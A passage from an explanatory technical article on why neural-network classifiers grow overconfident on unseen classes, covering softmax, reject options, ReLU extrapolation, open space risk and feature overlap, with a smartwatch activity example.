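At x = 10, the density is about 6 × 10⁻⁹ for running and 8 × 10⁻²³ for walking. Such a window would be extremely rare in either activity, but because the running density is so much larger, the probability of running is 1 minus about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. That is higher than the 0.9997 at x = 4, the centre of the running class. Many neural networks also become more confident far from their training data.

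Now suppose that 1% of the windows in use come from badminton, with a mean of 10 and the same standard deviation. The table shows the product of the two factors for several values of x.

| x | Confidence | Probability that the true label is known | Probability that the returned label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | almost 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | almost 1 | 0.9997 |
| 7 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.98 | 0.98 |
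| 8 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1 − 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

From x = 7 to x = 10, the classifier's confidence in "running" rises slightly, while the chance that "running" is right falls from 98% to less than one in a million. If badminton had a mean of −10, "running" would almost certainly be right at x = 10. The training data and the classifier would be the same in both cases, so neither can be used to tell which case applies.

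### Adding a constant to every logit

The tiny density at x = 10 might have served as a warning, but it disappears when the classifier compares running only with walking. Softmax loses information in a similar way. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same amount:

$$\frac{e^{z_k+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}}=\frac{e^{c}\,e^{z_k}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{z_j}}=p_k .$$

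Logits of 12 and 2 give the first class a softmax probability of 0.99995, and so do logits of 2 and −8, because the gap is 10 in both cases. If a large logit reflects a strong match, a window with the first pair of logits matches its class much better than a window with the second pair, but the confidence is the same. *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* (2021) describes the softmax output as the likelihood of a known class relative to the other known classes, so an unknown sample gets the label of the known class that fits best, even if the fit is poor.

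*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained on the ten classes of animals and vehicles in the CIFAR-10 image collection. Its confidence was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number from another collection, SVHN. The logarithm of the softmax denominator, which unlike the confidence changes when a constant is added to the logits, was 11.19 for the first image and 7.11 for the second.

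The contrast was less consistent across the whole SVHN collection, where using this quantity instead of the confidence improved FPR@95 from 0.485 to 0.356 but slightly worsened AUROC, from 0.919 to 0.910. One reason for caution is that the cross-entropy loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it is the same for logits of 12 and 2 as for 2 and −8. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) calls the common level of the logits an "extra degree of freedom". Training an ordinary classifier with this loss does not ensure that the level is lower for unfamiliar samples.

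### Why the failure is silent

Hsu and colleagues call these failures silent because they produce no explicit error. A badminton window is a 6 × 100 table of numbers, the same shape as any other window, so the software accepts it and returns a label with two probabilities as usual. By contrast, a window missing one of the six channels would not fit the network's first layer, and the program would normally stop with an error message.

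Training does not expose this problem either, because the watch's training set contains no badminton. Even if an engineer added a badminton window without adding a badminton label, $y_k$ in the cross-entropy formula would be 0 for both walking and running. The loss would then be zero whatever the classifier returned, so the window would not change the weights.

Testing doesn't reveal the problem either if the test windows come only from known classes. High accuracy and good calibration on walking and running don't show how the classifier will handle badminton. In everyday use, the watch has no true labels, so it cannot compute a loss that would reveal the problem.

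### Chow's rule for withholding a label

Engineers have long given classifiers a way to withhold a label. Chow described the classical rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and a withheld label costs t. If the most probable class has probability $p_{\max}$, returning it costs $1-p_{\max}$ on average, so the system should withhold the label when

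$$1-p_{\max}>t .$$

With t = 0.1, the watch would reject any window with confidence below 0.9. In the single-feature example, it would reject windows with x between about 1.45 and 2.55, midway between walking and running, but accept the window at x = 10.

Dalitz explains that Chow's rule gives the lowest possible rejection rate for a given error rate if all classes and their probabilities are known. Ambiguity is then the only reason to reject a sample. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this "ambiguity rejection" from "novelty rejection", which is meant for samples too different from the training data. Chow's rule provides only ambiguity rejection. Its guarantee about errors also fails if unseen classes are common. If half of a day's windows came from badminton and the classifier gave all of those confidence above 0.9, the watch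 would mislabel at least half of the windows it accepted.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) observe in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that MSP, the standard baseline for OOD detection, applies the same threshold to the same quantity. They show that MSP's decisions can be arbitrarily bad even when only one class is unseen. In one of their examples, all the known classes are equally probable for a given sample. For the watch, one window might have true probabilities of 0.5 for walking, 0.5 for running and 0 for badminton, while another might have 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99. The confidence is 0.5 for both, so no threshold can separate them.

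Conversely, a low-confidence sample may come from a known class. Li and colleagues tested ImageNet photographs that show objects from several known classes, so that more than one label could be right. Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty separated these photographs from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive what the best rule would be if the distribution of unseen samples were available. Suppose it costs 1 to label an unseen sample and nothing to reject it, while the other costs stay as before. The system should then reject a sample when

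$$(1-p_{\max})+\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}>t .$$

The first term measures ambiguity and the second measures novelty. If π is zero, only Chow's rule remains. With 1% badminton and t = 0.1, the watch would still reject windows between 1.45 and 2.55, and it would also reject every window above about 7.27. But the boundary at 7.27 depends on badminton's share and distribution, which the watch's designers do not know.

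*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that methods designed for OOD detection often make it harder to find misclassified samples from known classes. A change that helps a watch reject badminton as unknown might therefore make it worse at detecting when it has mixed up walking and running.

### Separate yes-or-no outputs

Another approach replaces softmax with one output per class, each answering yes or no independently. This is called a one-versus-rest or one-versus-all classifier. Each output applies the sigmoid function to its own logit:

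$$s_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_k}} .$$

If each class has its own sigmoid output, the outputs don't have to sum to one. For a badminton window with logits of −3 and −4, softmax would give walking 0.73, but the sigmoid outputs would be 0.05 and 0.02, so the system could return "neither". Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty*, recommend this design partly because it can express "none of the above". Adding a constant to all the logits also changes the sigmoid outputs, whereas it leaves softmax outputs the same. Subtracting 10 from logits of 12 and 2, for example, lowers the larger sigmoid output from 0.999994 to 0.88.

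An unseen activity can still get a high output. Training pushes the running output toward 1 for running windows and toward 0 for all others, but the only others in the watch's training data are walking windows. With perfect training, the running output again equals the probability of running given x and a known label, so in the single-feature example it is still 1 minus about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ at x = 10. Engineers could add windows from other activities as negative examples, but these may not resemble the next unseen activity.

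Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Unified Classification and Rejection*, combine the separate outputs into probabilities for the C known classes and one extra class for everything unseen. The extra class gets

$$p_{\text{unseen}}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{C}e^{z_j}} .$$

This formula gives the wrong ranking when applied to the ideal logits in the single-feature example. At x = 10, where the logits are −32 and 32, the unseen class gets a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, although badminton's true probability is above 0.999999. At x = 2, where both logits are zero, the unseen class gets one third, its highest value anywhere, although the window is almost certainly walking or running. Cheng and colleagues reduce this problem by representing each known class with a central point in feature space, so that the outputs fall as a sample gets farther from every centre. This adds the assumption that the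 features of unseen classes are far from the centres, and it helps only if they are.

Experiments with images support a modest benefit from sigmoid outputs. *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) reports lower confidence on unknown samples with sigmoid outputs than with softmax. Padhy and colleagues found better calibration on corrupted images, especially when the outputs also depended on distance from class centres. However, the distance-based version did poorly on AUROC because unseen images and misclassified known images often had similarly low confidence.

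Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, compared the two more directly by taking a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, replacing softmax with sigmoids and retraining only the last layer. On corrupted images, with house numbers as the unseen classes, AUROC rose from 0.779 to 0.806 and FPR@95 fell from 0.795 to 0.751, so three quarters of the house numbers were still accepted as known. Retraining the whole network might have changed this result.

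The difference was larger when the classifier kept updating during use. Li and Shelhamer tested Tent, which updates a network on incoming samples to make its predictions more confident. Half of the incoming images were house numbers, so Tent also trained the network to be more confident about images it could not label correctly. AUROC fell to 0.700 with softmax but rose to 0.830 with sigmoids, possibly because an update can make a sigmoid classifier more certain that an image belongs to none of its classes.

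## Why can confidence rise far from the training data?

In the single-feature example, the watch's confidence in running kept rising beyond the training data because the running logit grew along a straight line, which came from the normal distributions chosen for that example. However, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of neural networks has straight-line logits far from the data, whatever the training distribution. They also proved that these networks' confidence tends to 1 as the input moves away from the data in almost every direction.

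### A separate linear rule in each region

The family consists of networks built from rectified linear units (ReLU). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. A unit is "on" if its sum is positive and "off" otherwise. Suppose the measurements in a window change so slightly that no unit switches on or off. The units that are on pass their sums along unchanged and the others contribute nothing, so the network reduces to one multiplication and one addition:

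$$z(x)=Vx+a .$$

For the watch, x is the list of 600 measurements, V has one row of 600 slopes for each of the two classes, and a holds two constants. Functions of this form are called affine. Switching a unit changes V and a, so the network is piecewise affine, meaning that the space of possible windows divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own V and a.

Every region has flat sides, because a unit switches where an affine function crosses zero. The regions are also convex, so the straight line between two points in a region never leaves it. Hein and colleagues show that convolutions, residual connections and pooling preserve the piecewise affine form, so the theorem covers the convolutional networks commonly used for time series, as long as their units are ReLUs.

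### Following a ray outward

Multiplying every number in a window x by a growing factor α moves the window along a ray that starts at the origin. Each region is convex, so if two points on the ray lie in the same region, every point between them does too. The ray therefore cannot return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them.

In that last region, with $v_i$ as the row of V for class i, the gap between two logits is

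$$z_i(\alpha x)-z_j(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_i-v_j)\cdot x+(a_i-a_j).$$

The first term grows in proportion to the distance from the origin, while the second stays fixed. The score of the class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$ therefore exceeds every other score by a growing margin, and that class's softmax probability tends to 1.

The walking window used earlier to explain softmax had logits of 2.5 and 0.5, and the gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.881. Suppose this window already lies in the last region of its ray and the constants are zero. If every measurement triples, the gap becomes 6 and the confidence rises to 0.9975. At five times the original measurements, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995, even though no person walks with five times the usual acceleration.

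The theorem requires that no region's V contain two identical rows. If walking and running had the same row, the gap between their logits would be constant and the confidence would stop changing. Hein and colleagues find identical rows hard to imagine in a normally trained network. They also know of no way to enforce them during training, which would have been a remedy for the rising confidence. Rows could be identical if every unit in the last hidden layer were off throughout a region, since the logits would then equal their constants. The theorem says "almost every direction" because two different rows can still give equal values of $v_k\cdot x$ along particular rays, such as one that runs exactly between walking and running. These rays make up a zero share of all directions.

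The theorem describes confidence only in the limit, so confidence can fall along the way, for instance where a ray crosses from one class to another, and the rise may begin far out. To see how far out confidence becomes high, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on SVHN house numbers.

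The argument works from any starting point, not just the origin, because convexity applies to any straight line. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, prove a version in which one input grows while the rest stay fixed. They also cover methods that combine several networks, such as ensembles. Far from the data, each network's output settles, so the combined uncertainty settles too, rather than rising with distance. If three of five networks settle on walking and two on running, the average confidence in walking stays near 0.6. If all five settle on walking, it approaches 1.

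Experiments are consistent with the theorem. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compares several kinds of classifier on artificial two-dimensional data. All were fairly well calibrated on familiar samples. On OOD samples, every ReLU network gave extreme probabilities, while two Bayesian methods without a fixed network gave probabilities of about 0.5.

Units other than the ReLU need separate treatment. The GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, is standard in transformer networks. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small GELU networks to reproduce the curve x² between −3 and 3. In 14 of 15 networks, the output grew without limit on both sides of that range. These networks predicted a number rather than a class, but logits built from the same units could grow in the same way. Sigmoid units level off, and so did the output of a network built from them.

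### Open space

High confidence far from the training data matters because the classifier assigns that region to a known class. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, call the region far from any known sample "open space". With a linear boundary, every point on one side gets the same class, however far it is from the known samples. In the single-feature example, the watch labels every window above x = 2 as running, although nearly all running windows lie between 1 and 7.

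Scheirer and colleagues measure the problem as the share of a class's territory that lies in open space. With f(x) = 1 where the classifier assigns the class and 0 elsewhere, O for the open space, and S for a large ball that contains both O and the training samples of that class, the open space risk is

$$R_O(f)=\frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_S f(x)\,dx}.$$

If S extends to x = 100 and open space begins at 7, the running class covers 98 units, of which 93 are open space, so the risk is 0.95. Extending S to 1,000 raises the risk to 0.995. The measure depends on where someone draws S and how far from a sample open space begins, so it is better for describing the problem in general than for estimating its size in any application.

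Rejecting doubtful windows hardly changes the result, because Chow's rule removes only a narrow strip around x = 2. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) makes the same point about rejecting samples near a linear boundary. Scheirer and colleagues instead add a second boundary parallel to the first, which would confine the label "running" to a band such as x = 2 to 7. With more than one feature, though, the band still extends without limit in the directions parallel to the boundaries.

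Bendale and Boult prove that if each class's score falls with distance from the known samples, a threshold can remove the open space risk entirely. They caution that such a strict threshold may leave little room for new samples of the known classes. For example, a watch could avoid all open space by accepting only near-copies of its training windows, but it would then reject most ordinary runs.

### Networks whose confidence falls with distance

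Radial basis function (RBF) networks have scores of this kind. They compare a new sample with stored ones and add up contributions that shrink with distance:

$$z_k(x)=\sum_{l}\alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}.$$

Here $x_l$ is a stored sample, $\alpha_{kl}$ is its learned weight for class k, and γ sets how quickly its influence fades with distance. Far from every stored sample, all the logits approach zero, so softmax gives each class a probability close to 1/C. Hein and colleagues also prove this and give a formula for the distance at which all the probabilities come within a chosen margin of 1/C.

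Suppose the single-feature watch used an RBF network with γ = 0.1 and one stored sample per class, at 0 for walking and 4 for running. Each sample has a weight of 10 for its own class and 0 for the other. The confidence would be 0.9997 at x = 4, 0.98 at x = 7, 0.57 at x = 10 and 0.504 at x = 12. The label would still be running at x = 10, but a threshold on the confidence could now catch the error. With a larger γ, the confidence would fall at shorter distances from the stored samples, and the threshold would also reject some real runs.

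RBF networks show that high confidence far from the training data is a property of the architecture, not of classification itself. Hein and colleagues left open how to get a similar guarantee from ordinary neural networks. *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) pursues a related idea by stacking RBF layers and replacing softmax with separate yes-or-no outputs.

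### Why temperature scaling does not help

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended in their work on calibration, is a common correction for overconfidence. It divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature, which engineers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on known classes. A temperature of 2 reduces a gap of 10 between logits to 5 and lowers the confidence from 0.99995 to 0.993.

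If the window moves twice as far out, the gap is 20 before division and 10 after it, and the confidence is back at 0.99995. The temperature changes how far the window must move to reach a given confidence, but confidence still approaches 1. With two classes, a larger gap always means higher confidence, so the temperature doesn't change the order of samples by confidence, and the watch's AUROC and FPR@95 would stay the same. With more classes, the order can change somewhat, but the limit is still 1.

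### Do time-series windows go that far?

Preprocessing largely determines whether a time-series window can move outward. Some systems normalise each window separately, subtracting each channel's own mean and dividing by its own standard deviation. The squares of the T values in a channel then sum to T, so a window with n channels always has length

$$\lVert x\rVert=\sqrt{nT},$$

which is √600, or about 24.5, for the watch. Multiplying the raw measurements by five makes no difference, because the division cancels it. All normalised windows lie at the same distance from the origin, so none can follow a ray outward and the theorem has no direct application to them.

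This protection removes information about the size of the movement, which helps to distinguish running from walking. If the watch lies still in a locker, the division also enlarges faint sensor noise until it has the same variance as a run. A network may still be confident about such a window, but not because the window is far from the origin.

Scaling with fixed constants from the training data, as Pebrianto did, offers no such protection, so a reading far outside the training range stays far outside it. A wrong gain setting or a new machine that vibrates more strongly than any in the training data can produce such readings. A software error could too, for example if a watch reported acceleration in metres per second squared to a network trained on multiples of gravity. Three of the six channels would then be 9.8 times too large.

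*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested this kind of error on hospital data. The networks predicted whether intensive-care patients would die, using summaries of the measurements from the first 48 hours, such as minimum, maximum and mean. The researchers multiplied one randomly chosen summary by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and repeated the test 100 times for each multiplier. For most methods, AUROC fell as the multiplier grew and ended far below 0.5, so the networks were more certain about corrupted records than about genuine ones. A network with temperature scaling did no better. Two methods that model the data directly and two that represent uncertainty about the weights performed well.

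The test supports the theorem on data derived from time series, but it covers covariate shift rather than unseen labels, because every patient either survived or died. Also, few real measurements are 10,000 times too large.

Sensors also have a maximum reading, which they record whenever a signal exceeds it, so values cannot grow without limit even in unnormalised windows. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to such bounded data, which includes images. But networks can still be highly confident within a limited range. When Hein and colleagues clipped their enlarged noise images to the permitted range, much as a saturated sensor clips a signal, ordinary networks gave at least 98.7% of them a confidence above 0.95.

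### When confidence falls instead

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite tendency in image and text networks. On eight datasets, the more the test data differed from the training data, the closer predictions came to a constant that doesn't depend on the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the constant with the lowest training loss gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. A watch's classifier trained on equal numbers of walking and running windows would drift toward 0.5 for each.

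Kang and colleagues argue that the weights in later layers respond mainly to a few patterns common in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominate the output. They report exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network, and they studied mainly covariate shift.

The two results are compatible because Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis assumes inputs of limited magnitude, whereas Hein and colleagues let the magnitude grow without limit. An unfamiliar pattern may produce a weak response at ordinary magnitude, but multiplying the input by a large enough number makes that response large. Separately normalised windows all have the same magnitude, so Kang and colleagues' work on shrinking signals is more relevant to them, though it gives no guarantee and includes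 no time series.

Rocha and colleagues explain the difference partly by softmax, whose outputs cannot exceed 1. This limit cannot account for confidence, because the logits can keep growing while their softmax probability approaches 1. Rocha and colleagues also point to normalisation inside the network, which is more relevant. Layer normalisation rescales the values within a layer separately for each sample, which keeps the logits bounded, as Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) explain in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. Batch normalisation does not necessarily bound them, because it relies on constants from training, much like Pebrianto's scaling of the inputs. Confidence can still be high when the logits are bounded. For example, if the largest possible gap between logits is 10, confidence can reach 0.99995.

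### An extra class that wins far away

Rashid and colleagues change the network itself by adding an extra class for OOD samples. An ordinary extra class would not be enough, since its logit also follows a straight line far from the data and a known class may outgrow it. They therefore compute the extra logit from the squares of the features:

$$z_{C+1}=\sum_i w_i h_i^2+b,\qquad w_i>0 .$$

Squared features grow faster than the features, so this logit eventually exceeds the others. The table applies this to the walking window with features 2.0 and 0.5, assuming the features grow in proportion to the window. Both extra weights are 0.1 and the extra constant is −3.

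| Window multiplied by | Walking logit | Running logit | Extra logit | Walking probability without extra class | Walking probability with extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.6 | 0.881 | 0.876 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.9975 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 0.99995 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 25 | 5 | 39.5 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Rashid and colleagues prove that with this extra class, no known class's probability can tend to 1 along a ray, in any network. For ReLU networks, under a condition similar to Hein and colleagues', they prove that the extra class gets the highest probability in almost every direction. Both guarantees apply in the limit, so confidence can still be high at a finite distance. In the table, the watch still gives walking 99.2% confidence when the window is five times too large.

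Tests on five image collections used random noise multiplied by 10,000. On these samples, FPR@95 was at least 0.99 for ordinary networks and 0 for networks with the squared extra class.

The improvement was smaller for realistic images. For a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the average FPR@95 fell from 0.772 to 0.259. An ordinary extra class, without the squares, lowered it almost as much, to 0.275, so most of the improvement probably came from the training data both methods used, which included 300,000 random images as examples of the extra class. Someone building the watch would need a comparable collection of other movements.

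Several other methods limit confidence far from the training data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) replaces fixed weights with a normal distribution over possible weights, which keeps the limit on confidence below 1 when there are two classes. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out that this limit can still be too high. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines the classifier with a second network that separates familiar from unfamiliar samples, and proves that confidence falls as a sample moves away from the training data.

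### Unseen classes within the ordinary range

Distance from the training data explains little about a classifier's confidence on unseen classes whose signals have ordinary values. Hein and colleagues tested a digit classifier on images with pixel values in the normal range. Its average confidence was 0.991 on digits, 0.821 on handwritten letters, 0.654 on pictures of clothing and 0.463 on noise. The unseen images that most resembled digits got the highest confidence. But their CIFAR-10 network was more confident about noise (0.825) than about photographs of other objects from CIFAR-100 (0.764).

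The hospital data also show that distance from the training data may help little in detecting realistic differences. Ulmer and colleagues withheld whole groups of patients from training, such as those with epilepsy or thyroid disorders, and tested whether a network's uncertainty distinguished them from the rest. Even the methods that had detected the multiplied values largely missed every group except newborns, whose measurements differed most.

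An hour on an elliptical trainer may produce no accelerations larger than those of an ordinary run. If the watch labels that hour as running with a confidence of 0.99, the theorem does not explain the high confidence. A more likely cause is that the network computes similar features for both activities.

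## Why can an unseen class look familiar to the network?

A network may compute nearly the same features for two different activities, such as running and using an elliptical trainer. Researchers call this feature overlap, and the network tends to give both activities the same label with similar confidence. Overlap arises because training teaches the network only to separate its known classes, so it may discard information that would distinguish a new one.

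### Cycling with more confidence than walking

Suppose the watch's classifier uses a single feature, the step frequency f, which it measures as the strongest rhythm in the acceleration. In this invented example, people take about 1.8 steps a second when they walk and 2.6 when they run. After training, the running logit exceeds the walking logit by

$$10\,(f-2.2).$$

For a typical walking window, the gap is −4 and the confidence in walking is 0.982. When the wearer rides a bicycle, pedaling at 1.3 turns a second, the gap is −9 and the watch labels the window walking with a confidence of 0.9999. This cycling window is further from the boundary than typical walking, so any confidence threshold that accepts typical walking also accepts it.

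The raw measurements would give the cyclist away, because they lack the jolt of a foot hitting the ground. Suppose the network did measure these jolts, with a second feature g that is 1 if a window contains regular foot impacts and 0 if it doesn't. Every walking and running window has g = 1. For any number a, the gap

$$10f-a\,g-(22-a)$$

therefore gives the same outputs as before on every training window, with the same loss. The training data cannot determine a, but for cycling, where g = 0, the result depends heavily on it.

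| Value of a | Gap for walking at 1.8 Hz | Gap for cycling at 1.3 Hz | Label and confidence for cycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −9 | Walking, 0.9999 |
| 9 | −4 | 0 | Tie, 0.5 |
| 22 | −4 | 13 | Running, 0.999998 |

A system that compared g directly with the training windows would detect cycling, but the network's confidence is calculated without that comparison. A real network may not compute g at all. Step frequency already separates walking from running, so a filter that detected foot impacts would hardly reduce the loss.

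Real activities can be confused in similar ways. In *Hi-OSCAR*, McCarthy, Quirijnen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier that has no label for kicking and would call it cycling. They also point out that standing and riding in a lift are unrelated in meaning but involve almost the same movement. Their wearable sensors record air pressure, which changes as the lift rises. But a network trained only on standing, walking and running would hardly need the pressure reading to tell them apart, so a lift ride could still produce the features of standing.

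### Features that the last layer ignores

A network can also compute a feature that distinguishes an unseen class but barely use it in the output. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem in image classifiers to small weights in the last layer. A feature that helps recognise one class often has a weight near zero for another, so even a very unusual value hardly changes the second class's logit.

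They illustrate this with one ImageNet class, comparing 40 of its images with the unseen images that the network most confidently assigned to it. The average logit was 8.96 for the class's own images and 8.14 for the unseen ones, so the two groups are hard to tell apart by logit. Their own score, which also compares the unweighted features with the class average, separated them much more clearly, at 0.65 and 0.37. One class is little evidence about the others, but the arithmetic applies to any network with a linear last layer.

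Rabinowitz and colleagues relate this to the "familiarity hypothesis" that networks detect novelty by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. The watch might assign low confidence to an activity that lacks the rhythm of walking or running. But someone who runs while dribbling a basketball combines a runner's footfalls with an unfamiliar wrist movement, and the footfalls alone may be enough for the watch to label the activity "running" with high confidence. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) describes the same weakness in anomaly detection, where methods that rely only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose new features the network does not capture well.

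### Why confidence still carries some signal

Confidence is usually useful for detecting new classes in images, so networks must keep at least some of the information that reveals them. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) cites AUROC values between 0.75 and 0.99 in common tests. To explain this, it compares a deep network to a filter that lets through only the features that distinguish its known classes. Unfamiliar images seldom contain the patterns that the network's convolutional filters have learned, so the responses are usually weak, and the few patterns that do appear tend to form unusual combinations.

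The effect on confidence follows from writing each logit in terms of lengths and an angle:

$$z_k=\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_k .$$

This leaves out the constants, which Pearce and colleagues found to be small. The length of the feature vector, ‖h‖, reflects how strongly the input activates the learned patterns. The angle θ between the features and the weights of class k is small if the combination of features is typical of that class. If the watch's two weight vectors have length 1 and point in opposite directions, the gap between the logits is 2‖h‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between the features and the weights of the nearer class.

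| Window | Length of features | Angle | Gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical walking | 3 | 0° | 6 | 0.998 |
| Weak response | 1.5 | 0° | 3 | 0.953 |
| Unusual combination | 3 | 60° | 3 | 0.953 |
| Weak and unusual | 1.5 | 60° | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| Strong response in a familiar combination | 6 | 0° | 12 | 0.999994 |

In Pearce and colleagues' image networks, unseen data tended to produce shorter features and larger angles, which lower confidence. The shorter features resemble the shrinking signals that Kang and colleagues found on unfamiliar inputs. Cycling in the step-frequency example fits the last row instead, because its single feature indicates walking more strongly than actual walking does.

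With three or more classes, a larger angle doesn't always lower the confidence, and the arrangement of the weight vectors matters. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three handwritten digits several times, either freezing the last layer's weights in different arrangements or leaving them free to train. Although accuracy was about 99.5% every time, only evenly spread or freely trained weights gave a high AUROC for distinguishing the digits from pictures of clothing.

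To test the filter idea more broadly, they generated more than 100 million random black-and-white patterns and gave them to a network trained on tiny images of digits. The patterns with the highest confidence all contained traces of digits. This supports their account and also shows how the filter fails, since an input needs only some of a digit's features to get high confidence.

Pearce and colleagues would object to the cycling example. They argue that examples with one or two features mislead people about deep networks, because such simple models cannot filter anything. If a network measured dozens of patterns in a walking window, several would probably be missing in cycling, and its confidence might fall. The objection is fair for typical behaviour, but whether confidence falls for a particular activity still depends on how many of the learned patterns that activity shares.

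According to Rabinowitz and colleagues, some studies found shorter features for unseen classes and others found longer ones. Even within one dataset, some known classes can have shorter features than the unseen data while others have longer ones. A watch that flagged every window with short features could therefore reject slow walking and accept vigorous badminton.

### How much of the failure comes from overlap?

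Pearce and colleagues also investigated why confidence fails. They trained a network on each of five image collections, including handwritten digits, clothing and house numbers, and used the other four as unseen data. A score based on how evenly the softmax probabilities are spread reached an average AUROC of 0.884. Using an estimate of how common each feature vector was among the training data instead raised the average to 0.926.

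They attribute the difference, 4.2 points on a scale of 100, to two causes together. One is extrapolation, where the network is even more confident on unseen data than on its training data, as in the theorem about ReLU networks. The other is ambiguity between known classes, which rightly makes the network less confident on some familiar images. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, the gap between 0.926 and a perfect score, to feature overlap. The part attributed to overlap ranged from 0.5 points for the network trained on digits to 17.5 for the one trained on CIFAR-100's 100 classes.

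The 7.4 points are a remainder, so they include the effect of any weakness in the estimate of how common the features are. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that such weaknesses matter. They tested four ImageNet networks with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a sample's features lie from the nearest class centre, allowing for the spread of the training features in each direction. Keeping only the best directions for detecting a given set of unseen images raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. In those cases, the network's features contained the useful information, but differences in irrelevant features masked it.

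Nobody can choose these directions in advance. Li and colleagues found that, in one network, the directions that best revealed one unseen collection worsened detection on two others. This limits outlier exposure, which trains a network on examples from outside its label set, because the features that reveal those examples may not reveal the next unseen class.

Pearce and colleagues used unrelated datasets as unseen data, such as images of house numbers for a network trained on images of clothing. Unseen classes that resemble the known ones would probably overlap with them more, so 7.4 points is not a general estimate.

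The causes may contribute in different proportions on time series. In a test on the UCR archive, Lunardi and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.54 using confidence and 0.92 using the Mahalanobis distance, with equal accuracy on the known classes. By Pearce and colleagues' subtraction, overlap would account for at most 8 of the 46 points by which confidence fell short of a perfect AUROC. However, the unseen series came from other datasets, so differences in sensors and recording conditions may have made their features easier to separate.

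Overlap is more of a problem when known and unseen classes come from the same system. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) withheld half of the classes in three industrial datasets. Their paper, *Known Meets Unknown*, attributes unjustifiably high confidence to overlap between known and unseen classes. Their method adds random noise to a trained network's weights and measures how much its predictions change. These changes clearly separated known from unseen samples when the classes did not overlap. When the classes did overlap, so did the two groups' results, and the method needed two further classifiers to tell them apart.

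### Doubt about the label is a different question

Li and colleagues argue that these failures all occur because confidence measures how sure the classifier is about which known label applies, not whether any of them applies. They argue that better scores will not remove this problem.

They demonstrate this with a small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks. It labelled pictures of dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs was almost indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two groups. The pictures plainly showed dogs, so poor labelling of the test data cannot explain the result.

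Using a network's features instead of its confidence to detect unseen classes doesn't necessarily help. Li and colleagues trained a larger network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy on those classes. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. A network can tell a cat from a truck by its fur or its face, which dogs also have, so training didn't require it to learn the differences between cats and dogs.

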